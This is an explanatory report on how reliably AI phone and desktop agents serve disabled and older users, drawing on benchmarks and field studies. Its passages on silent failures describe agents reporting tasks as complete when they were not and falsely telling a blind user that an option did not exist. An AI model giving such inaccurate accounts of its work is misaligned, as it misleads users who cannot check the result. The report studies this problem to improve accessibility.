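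Training a recogniser on one person's voice can help, but may take a lot of work. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), one person with dysarthria read 92 hours of text aloud, mostly to train a recogniser, and took long breaks because recording was tiring. The person then used the trained recogniser every day in a mobile app, and provided another 8.8 hours of data by correcting its mistakes.

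The number of wrong words in a transcript is a poor predictor of the harm they do. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one error, and another as "how to spell exercise", which has two. An agent could act correctly on the second transcript but not on the first.

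In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared faulty and correct transcripts of 1,567 dysarthric utterances, using software that identifies the type of request and its details, such as names and times. The software identified the same type of request in both transcripts 82.5% of the time, but the details scored only 52% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented ones.

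So an agent will often open the right app and take the right kind of action with the wrong details. In the pharmacy app, it might order the wrong strength, and the order would otherwise look normal. A phone agent may do better than the software in this test because it can compare the transcript with the screen. For example, a garbled drug name matters much less if the user's list contains only one drug.

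Language models can also repair transcripts, but they do it partly by guessing. After Zheng and colleagues trained several models for the job, the best score for details rose to about 60%. *Re-Sonance* (2026) describes a system that turns dysarthric Mandarin into clearer speech. It reports that language models can fill in missing content, though the system worked less well for people with more severe dysarthria. Models can also "correct" words that were already right. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) reduced this problem by giving the model the recogniser's confidence in each word. An agent could use the same scores to decide when to read a request back to the user.

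**Typing and symbols.** Many people who can't rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes text keyboards and symbol boards that a device reads aloud. People who don't read can choose symbols or individual speech sounds. Frisch, Wade and colleagues note in *It's Complicated* (2026) that speech can exceed 150 words per minute, while writing with AAC can be as slow as two.

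Someone who writes two words per minute would need four minutes to write "Reorder my amlodipine and have it sent home". The man in the earlier example could choose "Reorder", the basket and "Place order" himself in about half a minute. The slower writer would probably scan more slowly too, but even at a third of the man's speed, the three choices would take less than a minute and a half. An agent would save the slower writer time only on longer tasks, or if a single symbol could stand for the whole request.

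Prediction software can speed up writing by suggesting words or whole sentences, but Frisch and colleagues warn that its suggestions can be wrong and that proper names are hard to predict. Drug names may be just as hard. With an agent, one model may predict what the person wants to say and another may infer what they mean by it. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites research in which some AAC users under time pressure gave up some authorship to a language model for speed, while others worried about authenticity. A suggestion that is close enough for conversation may not be close enough for a medicine order.

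### Deaf users

Deaf people can generally see, tap and type, so an agent that accepts text and shows its steps on screen should cause them few special problems, unlike one that depends on voice. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing people who use speech, or were interested in using it with assistants, to give commands to Amazon's Alexa on a device with a screen.

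Alexa recognised every word from half of the participants and nothing from two of them, who often could not wake the device. Error rates for the others ranged from 0.6% to 31%. Several people were surprised by how well it worked, and one had avoided voice devices for years. An average would therefore be little help to a deaf person in predicting whether voice will work for them, and they can only find out by trying it.

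The participants also tried a touchscreen on which a language model suggested commands, and having a researcher repeat their words to Alexa. Average usability scores were 59.6 out of 100 for speaking to Alexa directly, 62.5 for speaking through the researcher and 63.5 for touch, which are too close to show that any method was more usable. Some people liked seeing their options, but the buttons moved and each choice took about two seconds to load. One participant wanted captions of their own command so they could see whether Alexa had got it wrong. Captions would be just as useful with a phone agent.

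Text doesn't suit every deaf person either. DeVries and colleagues offered a questionnaire in American Sign Language because some deaf people are not native English speakers. Most participants were very interested in an assistant that understands signing.

There appear to be no studies of deaf people using agents that make phone calls for them. Such an agent could help by, for example, ringing a pharmacy that takes orders only by phone. But a deaf person can't listen in on the call, much as a blind person can't follow an agent that works on a silent screen. A live transcript and a way to type corrections would let a deaf user follow the call and step in. A summary afterwards would be much less useful, because the agent might already have agreed to the wrong thing.

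### Cognitive and learning disabilities, and dementia

An agent can help people with cognitive or learning disabilities by simplifying an app. It could turn the pharmacy's crowded screen into one question in plain words, perhaps with a picture of each box of tablets. It can also support memory, for instance by tracking when someone last placed an order or which step they have reached.

An agent that simplifies a screen has to decide what to leave out, and the person may never learn that there was another option. An agent that saves a person's choices can keep applying an old one, such as sending every order to an address the person no longer likes to use. Dementia adds the risk of repeated requests, which an agent could easily miss. A man who forgets that he ordered his tablets yesterday may ask again today, and an agent that carries out both requests correctly would leave him with twice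 as many as he needs. He may also be unable to judge the result, because he no longer remembers what he asked for.

In supported decision-making, a person makes their own decision with whatever help they need, such as a simpler explanation, more time or a talk with someone they trust. In substituted decision-making, a guardian or relative decides for them. An agent that supports a decision would explain how the two boxes of tablets differ and wait for an answer. If it picks the usual box without asking, it has made the decision for the person, even if the choice was a good one.

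The aim is close to self-determination, which *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes as an essential skill for daily life. The paper reviews digital assistants meant to strengthen this skill in people with intellectual disabilities or autism. By that standard, a person should become better at choosing, and an agent can undermine this by finishing tasks with too little input from them.

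*Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies ways in which people give up control to AI models. In the severe cases, people can't manage basic activities without consulting a model, or a model makes choices and acts for them across many parts of life. People with cognitive disabilities may face a greater risk of this, because they may find it harder to notice a poor choice and other people may be quicker to let the agent decide for them. This is only an inference, since the paper's cases come from AI users in general.

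People with memory impairment and their caregivers may also disagree about who should be in charge. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), most older adults with memory impairment wanted an agent to take an active part in decisions about their health. One 69-year-old man imagined his family talking things over first and then holding a second meeting with the agent. Several caregivers wanted the final say, especially over decisions that affected them. These views were about a possible agent rather than experience with one on a phone. Even so, letting a caregiver approve every order may prevent mistakes but take decisions away from the user.

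### Older adults

Old age is not a disability, and many older people use their phones without difficulty. Others have never learned how an app works, and a screen reader or switch would not solve that problem. Zhan and colleagues built *ElderBench*, a set of 249 requests for 20 apps, from interviews with 28 people in China aged 59 to 84, who described tasks they would like an agent to do.

Many of the requests were short or indirect. About 38% left out necessary information, and 19% hinted at what the person wanted, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Another 13% referred to something on the screen, such as "this number". The best of nine models and agents completed 49.8% of the tasks. That figure probably understates what the agents can do, because nearly half of the tasks counted as successes only if the agent followed a route a person had recorded. On the other tasks, which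 agents carried out in live apps, the best score was 76%.

To find out how much the wording mattered, the researchers rewrote 100 requests as clear instructions. The agent AutoGLM then completed 61 instead of 37, and a general-purpose model improved from 23 to 46. Zhan and colleagues attributed 57% of the 63 AutoGLM failures they examined to misunderstanding the request or trying to do something impossible. Sometimes AutoGLM treated a hint as a question, so a person who complained that the phone was too quiet might get an explanation instead of having the volume raised.

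The results don't show that older people are harder for agents to understand than younger ones. Zhan and colleagues compared older people's requests with instructions from another benchmark, not with younger people's requests, and rewriting helped even when requests were already explicit. The agents also received only a single instruction and couldn't ask what the person meant. A clarifying question might have prevented some failures, and the researchers recommend that agents ask one when a request is incomplete.

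Many older adults have disabilities, since sight, hearing, movement and memory can all decline with age. Two of the requests Zhan and colleagues quote are from people who couldn't see or hear something properly. People whose abilities change gradually may not think of themselves as disabled or know that their phone has accessibility settings. An agent that adapts only when those settings are on would miss these people.

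## How often agents complete tasks correctly

The woman who takes amlodipine has to reorder it every month, so she needs to know how often an agent will place the order correctly, which she can't learn from one success. Published success rates for agents range from under a third to over 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and the tasks. Most are based on a single attempt at each task.

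### Measuring success

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of blind computer users, sorts an agent's attempts into three groups. A success completes the whole task. A partial completion gets at least one necessary step right but doesn't finish. A failure makes no valid progress, produces the wrong result or gets stuck in a loop.

In the pharmacy app, the agent succeeds if it orders and pays for the right tablets and has them sent to the right address. If it fills the basket but doesn't place the order, it has partly completed the task. It fails if it never finds the list of prescriptions or if it orders the wrong strength, although the second failure is much worse for the patient.

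None of these labels describes consistency, which means succeeding every time on the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, distinguish two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of n test runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

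C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Pass@3 for the same task is 100%, because any three runs include at least one success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several answers and keep the best one. Someone ordering medicine needs pass^k.

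### Why a good average can disappoint

Most phone tasks take many steps, so small chances of error add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step would complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.7% of its steps right.

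The same formula applies to repeating a whole task. An agent that reorders the tablets correctly 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of doing so ten times in a row. Over ten monthly orders, the woman would have about a 40% chance of at least one incorrect order.

Independence means that the result of one step or attempt doesn't affect the next, which is rarely true of agents. The 67% figure also assumes that a single wrong step ruins the task, but an agent that opens the wrong menu can often go back. An agent that corrected half of its mistakes would have an effective success rate of 99% per step and would complete 82% of 20-step tasks.

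In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from mistakes, using AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone. In 80 cases, they restored the phone to its state just after an agent's first mistake and had various agents take over. MobileRun, a framework that makes a model reassess the screen and replan, completed 79% of these tasks from a fresh start and 68% from the mistake. For FinalRun, another framework, the rate fell from 66% to 44%. Agents can therefore recover from many mistakes, but some actions, such as placing an order, can't be undone by pressing "Back".

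Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either, because an agent is much more likely to succeed at some tasks than at others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three models three times each on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. The third column below shows how often all three runs would have succeeded if every run of every task had the same chance of success.

| Model | Average success | Three out of three, if independent | Three out of three, measured |
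|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 35% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 19% | 45% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 13% | 36% |

The models were far more consistent than the simple formula predicts, but less consistent than their averages suggest. In a longer test, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so about 42% of tasks worked on some attempts and failed on others. These tasks may cause users the most trouble, because one that works nine times out of ten can fail after a user has come to rely on it, whereas she will soon give up on one that never works.

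### Eight blind users over three weeks

The best evidence from disabled people's everyday use comes from Kodandaram and colleagues, who built OLLA, a computer-use agent for blind Windows users. The user opens OLLA with a keyboard shortcut and gives a command in ordinary language. At each step, a model uses a screenshot and the accessibility tree to choose an action, and OLLA gives audio feedback after each action.

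Eight blind screen-reader users, aged 24 to 68, used OLLA on their own computers for three weeks. They ranged from beginners to experts. The researchers encouraged them to give at least ten commands a day, and they averaged between seven and eight. They gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel, Outlook, Zoom and Spotify. Many were variations on the same request, such as inserting tables of different sizes, so the researchers counted 304 distinct tasks.

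The participants used OLLA with GPT-5. Afterwards, the researchers gave the same commands to four other models, opening a new copy of the application each time. Four people did the tasks themselves to determine the necessary steps, then judged every attempt.

| Model | Success | Partial completion | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
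| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet could be due to chance. The comparison may also put GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage, because it was tested on people's own computers with whatever was already open, while the others started with a clean application.

When GPT-5 completed a task only partly, it finished an average of 68% of the necessary steps. It did best on requests that correspond to one visible control, such as changing a font or inserting a page break. Success rates also varied by application, from 65% in Calculator to 35% in OneNote.

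The researchers classified what went wrong in each unsuccessful attempt. An attempt could have more than one fault, so the shares overlap.

| Type of failure | Example | Share of GPT-5's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong control | Looks for Word's "Protect Document" under the Home tab when it is under Review | 24.6% of all unsuccessful attempts |
| Hidden path | Sets narrow margins but not custom ones, which need a further dialog box | 21.4% of all unsuccessful attempts |
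| Habit | Goes to the Review tab to insert a comment when the option on screen is under Home | 17.1% of all unsuccessful attempts |
| Lost constraint | Changes the font to Arial but forgets to change the size to 14 | 20.6% of partial completions |
| Failure to stop | Adds a new sheet in Excel, then keeps adding more | 17.6% of partial completions |
| Final button not pressed | Selects PDF as the format but never presses "Save" | Not given |

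All of these failures could happen in the pharmacy app. An agent that forgets a constraint might order the right tablets but send them to an old address. One that doesn't stop might order them twice, and one that misses the final button would leave them in the basket. In hidden-path failures, the agent sometimes also gave the user false information. In one case, it said Word had no option for the margins they wanted.

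The 52.5% success rate applies only to the tasks people chose to give the agent. In interviews, some participants said they had avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. Some also stopped trying the kinds of task that had repeatedly failed. For example, after trouble with advanced formatting in Word, people avoided similar edits in OneNote. Abandoning those tasks probably raised the measured success rate, because the agent would have failed at many of them. Nobody knows how it would have done on banking tasks, which are among the tasks where an agent's help could matter most.

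The study had only eight participants, and its models, including GPT-5, are no longer current. OLLA also ran on Windows, so its success rate can't be used as an estimate for phone agents. The list of failures is likely to stay useful for longer, since phone apps also have hidden menus and final buttons.

### Apps that agents could not operate

An early test on Android had even lower success rates, and inaccessible apps were a large part of the reason. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* introduced DailyDroid, a set of 75 everyday Android tasks. The tasks span 25 apps and include setting a timer, finding a route and posting on Reddit. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, each attempted every task twice, once with only the text of the accessibility tree and once with a screenshot as well, for a total of 300 trials.

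The agents completed 91 of the 300. Success ranged from 27% for GPT-4o with text alone to 33% for o4-mini with screenshots.

In 96 trials, nearly half of all failures, the run ended early because the agent could not retrieve the app's interface. In other failed trials, one vital element was missing, such as the title box in Calendar or the search bar in Google Books. Screenshots were of limited help because the software could act only on elements in the interface tree. The model could sometimes identify the next step from a screenshot, but the software could not press a button that was missing from the tree.

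However, the apps may not have caused every gap. The test used an old version of Android because the accessibility service couldn't fetch detailed trees for most system apps on a newer one. The software that simplified the trees for the models may also have dropped some elements.

The models also made their own mistakes. They mixed up the surname and phone number fields for a new contact, and entered the 5 before the 2 when setting a 25-minute timer. As with OLLA, they sometimes failed to press the final button, in this case to send a message.

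The researchers stopped each run after ten steps. Ten of o4-mini's attempts hit that limit, often because the model was correcting its own errors, so a higher limit would probably have improved its score. GPT-4o and o4-mini are also much weaker than current models. DailyDroid is therefore a poor guide to how often a phone agent succeeds today, but it is still good evidence that faults in the accessibility tree affect agents that rely on it.

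### Newer models on phone benchmarks

Scores on phone benchmarks have risen a long way since then. The table gives recent results from three of them.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 tasks on a simulated phone | MobileRun 81.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.5%, GPT-5.4 56.0% |
| MobileWorld, screen-only tasks | 117 longer tasks on a simulated phone, 73 of them across several apps | Qwen-UI-Agent 82.1%, Kimi K3 74.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 67.5% |
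| MobileWorld-Real | More than 400 tasks in over 100 apps on real phones | Qwen-UI-Agent 92.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 84.7% |

The first two AndroidWorld scores are from Lim and colleagues, and the third is from *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026). *Trace2World* (2026) compares the MobileWorld scores. The results on real phones come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by the Alibaba team that built the agent.

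All of these scores are above OLLA's 52.5% and far above DailyDroid's 33%. The exact improvement is unknown because the tasks differ and nobody appears to have rerun DailyDroid's tasks or OLLA's commands with current models. There appear to be no published AndroidWorld scores for the newest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table probably understates what the best phone agents can now do.

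A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. On 104 AndroidWorld tasks, Lim and colleagues found that Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 46% when used directly and 80% inside MobileRun. FinalRun's published AndroidWorld score is 97.4%, but it scored 71.6% when they ran it with Gemini Flash 3.0. So even if a model is reported to complete most phone tasks, an app built on it may not.

Agents also score much lower on harder tasks. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), MAI-UI-235B scored 76.7% on AndroidWorld but 39.7% on the harder MobileWorld, and Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 63.7% to 12.8%. Newer models have closed much of this gap on phones, but a similar one has appeared on desktop computers. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 13.9% of tasks on the harder OSWorld-v2, where it scored 40% for partial progress.

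The result on real phones is the most relevant to daily life, but it also has the clearest conflict of interest. The Alibaba team created MobileWorld-Real and used its own collection of over 100 phones for both training and evaluation, which could give Qwen-UI-Agent an advantage over its rivals. That wouldn't explain why the rivals also did well, scoring around 85%. They scored lower in simulation, although the team argues that real phones are harder for agents. The most likely reason is that the tasks in MobileWorld-Real are easier.

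Even with a 92% success rate, someone who gave the agent ten such tasks would have only about a 43% chance of getting all ten done, assuming each task succeeds or fails independently.

### Right once and right every time

Current models also make occasional mistakes on much simpler problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one version could solve the others.

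The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Compounding would produce a drop of roughly this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would give four correct answers in a row about 89% of the time if its errors were independent.

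Weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between getting at least one answer right and getting all of them right ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. This could matter on phones because developers often save money by giving easier tasks to smaller models. A request such as "turn on captions" may look easy enough for a small model but still be important to the person who made it.

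Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people. This is a problem for agents that use screenshots to get round poor labels. If the pharmacy shows the strength of the tablets only in a photograph of the box, the woman's screen reader can't read it, and the agent has to rely on visual perception, its least dependable ability.

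Humanity's First Exam asks questions that need only an answer, with no apps to operate, so it doesn't measure how often phone agents fail. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so a model's error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. But an agent may have to interpret 20 screens to complete one task, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

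Agents can also be inconsistent because the screen changes. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two runs of a desktop task that were the same for four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores. A slow-loading page or an unrelated pop-up can make an agent take different steps.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues investigated which causes of inconsistency matter most. They first removed the randomness from how three smaller models choose their output, which made two more consistent and one less consistent. Then they made cosmetic changes to the screen, which reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61% to 56%.

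Clearer instructions had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's share from 45% to 58%. It reached 63% when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failed attempt and let the agent try again, up to five times. These gains are probably larger than a real user could achieve. The researchers wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the scoring program, and the simulated user had access to the scores, whereas a blind user may not know that an attempt has failed.

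### What benchmarks leave out

Researchers need to be able to repeat and score benchmark tasks, so benchmarks tend to use clear requests, a phone in a known state and results that a program can check. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but each removes a difficulty of daily use.

Real requests are often vague. In ElderBench, agents completed older people's requests far more often after researchers rewrote them as clear instructions. Most benchmarks test agents on similarly clear instructions with no typing or speech errors, so someone whose speech recogniser garbles the name of a drug should expect worse results than the scores suggest.

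Benchmark phones are reset after every attempt, so a mistake in one task can't affect the next. On a real phone, it can. Suppose that in March the agent adds 10 mg tablets to the basket instead of 5 mg ones. The user notices in time and cancels the order, but the tablets stay in the basket. In April, the agent adds the 5 mg tablets, presses "Place order" and buys both. A benchmark would reset the basket before the April order, so it might count the same taps as a success.

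Many tests also avoid the most consequential tasks. DailyDroid, for example, left out payments, other irreversible actions and anything that needed sensitive personal data. This was reasonable, since the testers couldn't make 300 purchases, but the results include almost nothing about the kinds of task that the OLLA participants were afraid to delegate. Tests on real phones cover more of the interruptions and permission requests that simulated phones lack. In the Alibaba team's setup, however, a person can take over for logins, payments and confirmations, which may be the hardest steps for a blind user to take over.

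*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that a final score shows whether an agent completed a task, but not how reliably it carried it out. An agent that opens three wrong screens and changes a setting by accident can still get full marks if the final state passes the check. A sighted user might see this happen and change the setting back, but a blind user may find out only when the phone starts to behave differently.

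Benchmarks rarely include assistive technology. Kodandaram and colleagues cite research in which computer-use agents performed worse under assistive technology conditions. Phone benchmarks don't appear to test whether an agent works with the TalkBack screen reader running, or whether it leaves the screen reader's focus where the user can find it, so an agent that completes every task in AndroidWorld could still leave a blind person lost on an unfamiliar screen.

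## Whether users can tell that the agent made a mistake

The harm a mistake does depends partly on whether the user finds out in time. Suppose the agent reaches the pharmacy's sign-in page, stops and tells the woman it can't go on. This is a visible failure. She has lost a minute or two, but she knows she still has to order her tablets.

In a silent failure, the agent does the task wrongly or not at all and reports it as done. The woman might hear that her tablets are on their way when they are still in the basket, and find out only when she runs out.

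In an omission, the result is valid but the user never learns of a better option. For example, the agent might order the right tablets with paid delivery and not mention that the pharmacy also delivers free. Even a careful check of the order would not reveal the free option, because every detail of the order is correct.

### A week of requests from four people

The most detailed count of these failures comes from a field study that Peng and colleagues ran before they built Morae. Its four blind or low-vision participants worked in fields such as accounting, software engineering and education, and none had used an agent before. For a week, they gave everyday web tasks to a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent. The researchers had told the agent not to take risky steps by itself, such as paying for an order or deleting files from cloud storage, so the results probably leave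 out the most harmful mistakes.

The participants made 638 different requests. Of these, 22 were greetings or compliments to the agent, 12 were questions about what a website could do, and 28 were impossible, such as booking a hotel through the shopping site Target. Two annotators used screenshots and the agent's logs to judge the outcomes of the other 576.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of 576 |
|---|---|---|
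| Agent did not report the task as complete | 92 | 16% |
| Reported complete, and correct | 189 | 33% |
| Reported complete, but the agent made an execution error | 113 | 20% |
| Reported complete, but the request lacked necessary details | 107 | 19% |
| Reported complete, but several options fitted the request | 75 | 13% |

The agent reported 484 tasks as complete, but the annotators judged 295 of those reports (61%) inaccurate. Feasible requests succeeded 33% of the time overall and 39% of the time when the agent reported success, so a report of completion gave users little information about whether the task had succeeded.

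The annotators were strict, though. The 113 execution errors are clear silent failures. For example, the agent reported that it had added the cheapest item to the cart when it had never sorted the results by price. In the other 182 cases, the agent made choices that the participant had left open, without asking.

In 107 of those cases, the request lacked a necessary detail. Someone might ask for a flight between two airports without giving a date, and the agent would leave the field empty or keep the website's default. An empty date field means the task has failed, but a default of economy class may be what the person wanted. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request equally well, as with the equally cheap flavours of sparkling water. These are closer to omissions, because the person got something they asked for but didn't hear about the other options.

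If only execution errors count, 23% of the agent's reports of success were false. Including requests with missing details raises this to 45%. Even the lower rate is a serious problem for a user who has no other way of knowing what happened.

The 95% figure from the follow-up interviews suggests that participants rarely noticed when they had missed an alternative. One participant said that without the interview they would never have known about the other products at the same price. However, the figure is based on only a few cases per person. Each interview covered three ambiguous tasks, for a total of 12. No whole number out of 12 comes to 95%, so the figure may count separate choices within a task.

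This agent was weak by today's standards, and current phone agents surely make fewer false reports because they fail less often. But a better agent can still report its remaining failures as successes. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens when disabled people use current phone agents.

### Why agents are hard to follow by ear

A sighted person can watch an agent work and catch some of these errors as they happen. This is harder with a screen reader, and the way blind people do tasks themselves helps explain why. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people as they each did the same 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, such as making a chart in Excel or changing the speed of a video.

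The sighted people mostly pointed and clicked. They completed 99% of the tasks and took an average of 92 seconds. The blind and low-vision people completed 85% of the tasks, took an average of 211 seconds and never used the mouse. They pressed about 179 keys per task, and nearly three-quarters of those presses only moved the focus, which is the screen reader's current position, from one item to another.

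They also checked their work as they went, which the researchers call "verify-before-commit". They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking before doing anything else, listened for confirmations such as "Saved" or "Added to cart", and often repeated an action to confirm its outcome. Sighted people rarely repeated actions because they could see the result.

An agent that uses screenshots and a mouse works much as the sighted group did. A sighted user can see the pointer land on the wrong button and take over the mouse, but a screen-reader user hears only what the screen reader announces. The agent may have clicked something else before the announcement ends. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* that an error in the second step of a ten-step task can spread through all the later steps before the user hears about it.

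Taking over from the agent is also difficult, because the user first has to find out which window is open and where the focus is. In the recordings, switching between applications often reset the focus, and blind participants had to find their place again even though they had made the switch themselves. If an agent had made the switch, they might also not have known which application they were in.

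Phones probably have the same problem. If an agent taps through three screens, a TalkBack user may not know how to get back to the first. An agent working on an invisible second display could be even harder to follow, because the user's screen reader may have nothing to read until the agent hands over control.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also gave the 60 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, under three conditions.

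| Condition | What the agent had | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Mouse, keyboard and a view of the full screen | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Keyboard only | Keyboard and a view of the full screen, with a screen reader running | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Magnified | Mouse, keyboard and a view enlarged to 150% | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

In the keyboard-only condition, the number of completed tasks fell from 47 to 25, mostly because the model coped badly without a mouse. For instance, after a dialog box opened, it often kept typing into the wrong application. The test doesn't show that agents break down when a blind person's screen reader is on, because the agent could still see the whole screen and had no access to the screen reader's speech or the accessibility tree, which a blind person works from.

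The magnified condition also only roughly imitates a person using a magnifier. The agent often lost track of where things were outside its enlarged view, whereas someone who has used a magnifier for years has probably learned which way to move. Because no blind or low-vision person supervised the agent in any condition, the results can't show how many of its errors a user would have caught. They do suggest that developers can't make an agent easier to follow just by telling it to use the keyboard, at least not without making it much less reliable.

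In all three conditions, the agent sometimes carried out every intermediate step but left out the last one, such as pressing "Save" after choosing to export a file as a PDF. OLLA, the agent for blind Windows users, made the same mistake. This error is hard to notice by ear because every action the user hears about is correct. A user who waits to hear "Saved" would catch it, provided that the agent doesn't talk over the silence or move on before the user notices it.

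### Which errors people catch

A much larger survey gives some idea of which AI errors disabled people notice, although it covers image descriptions, captions and voice assistants rather than agents. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) surveyed 1,735 AI users in 2025, of whom 1,070 were disabled. Voice assistants are the closest of these tools to a phone agent because they also act for the user. Participants described assistants that had phoned an ex-partner or sent profanity to a colleague. Some assistants didn't speak the result of a command, so a blind user couldn't tell whether it had worked.

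Following up on the same survey in *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) found that 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images (21%) had been harmed by one of its mistakes, compared with 9% of sighted users. For captions, 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users reported harm, compared with 4% of nondisabled users.

Some of this difference comes from how people use the tools. Half of the blind and low-vision users relied on image descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users, and some used them to read medical or financial documents. The survey figures also leave out every error that nobody discovered.

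One participant used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by going over the information with another person. Another asked AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it told them to chew four tablets twice a day. The mistake was obvious because the medication was an ointment. An order for 10 mg tablets instead of 5 mg would not be obviously wrong, because both are real products.

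Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to rate image descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to rate captions that way (50% against 59%). The foundation's researchers suspect that disabled people detect errors more easily in captions than in image descriptions. This is plausible, since most of the disabled people who used descriptions couldn't compare them with the picture, whereas 473 of the 527 disabled caption users had full hearing and could compare the captions with the speech. But nondisabled people could hear the speech too, so this doesn't explain why they rated captions more highly than disabled users did.

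Other research suggests that people who can't see an AI tool's mistakes tend to believe its output. A review in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes blind and low-vision people who were almost as certain of a recognition tool's wrong answers as of its right ones.

Some people notice that something is wrong but blame themselves. In interviews with six blind and low-vision people, Sakib and colleagues found that participants often blamed bad descriptions on their own photographs, saying that the light was wrong or the camera too close. Users of a phone agent might similarly assume that they had worded a request badly. Sometimes they will be right, as with the requests that lacked a travel date. But users who wrongly blame themselves may reword the request and trust the agent just as much the next time.

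Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason users miss mistakes. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, watched 12 blind people use AI tools of their choice on spreadsheets, and all of them checked the results. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions in which beginners made charts with AI. The comparison isn't fair, because the spreadsheet users had tasks where accuracy mattered. But even though they tried hard, the spreadsheet users missed about half of the visual errors, including wrong colours and charts with parts cut off.

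### Logs, sounds and follow-up questions

Most agents keep some record of what they do. TaxyAI showed its reasoning and actions as a numbered list. Participants in the field study found that they could use the list to trace its steps, but could seldom tell accurately from it whether a task had succeeded, because such a log records what the agent tried to do. If the agent taps the wrong "Reorder" button, the entry may read "Tapped Reorder", just as it would for the right one. Listening to the whole log also takes time.

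A more useful log would record what changed on the screen after each action. An entry such as "Basket now contains amlodipine 10 mg, 28 tablets" would alert the woman to the mistake, but it would be accurate only if the agent read the screen correctly.

Sounds are quicker to follow. Participants in the field study asked for cues while the agent was working, and Morae plays a click when it selects something, a typing noise when it fills in a field and a separate tone when it needs an answer. From these sounds, users can tell that the agent is still working and roughly what it is doing, but not which button it pressed. Morae also plays a confirmation sound when it classifies an action as successful, so a failure it doesn't detect may sound the same as a success. Deafblind people who read the phone through a braille display can't use these sounds and need the agent to send the same information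 as text.

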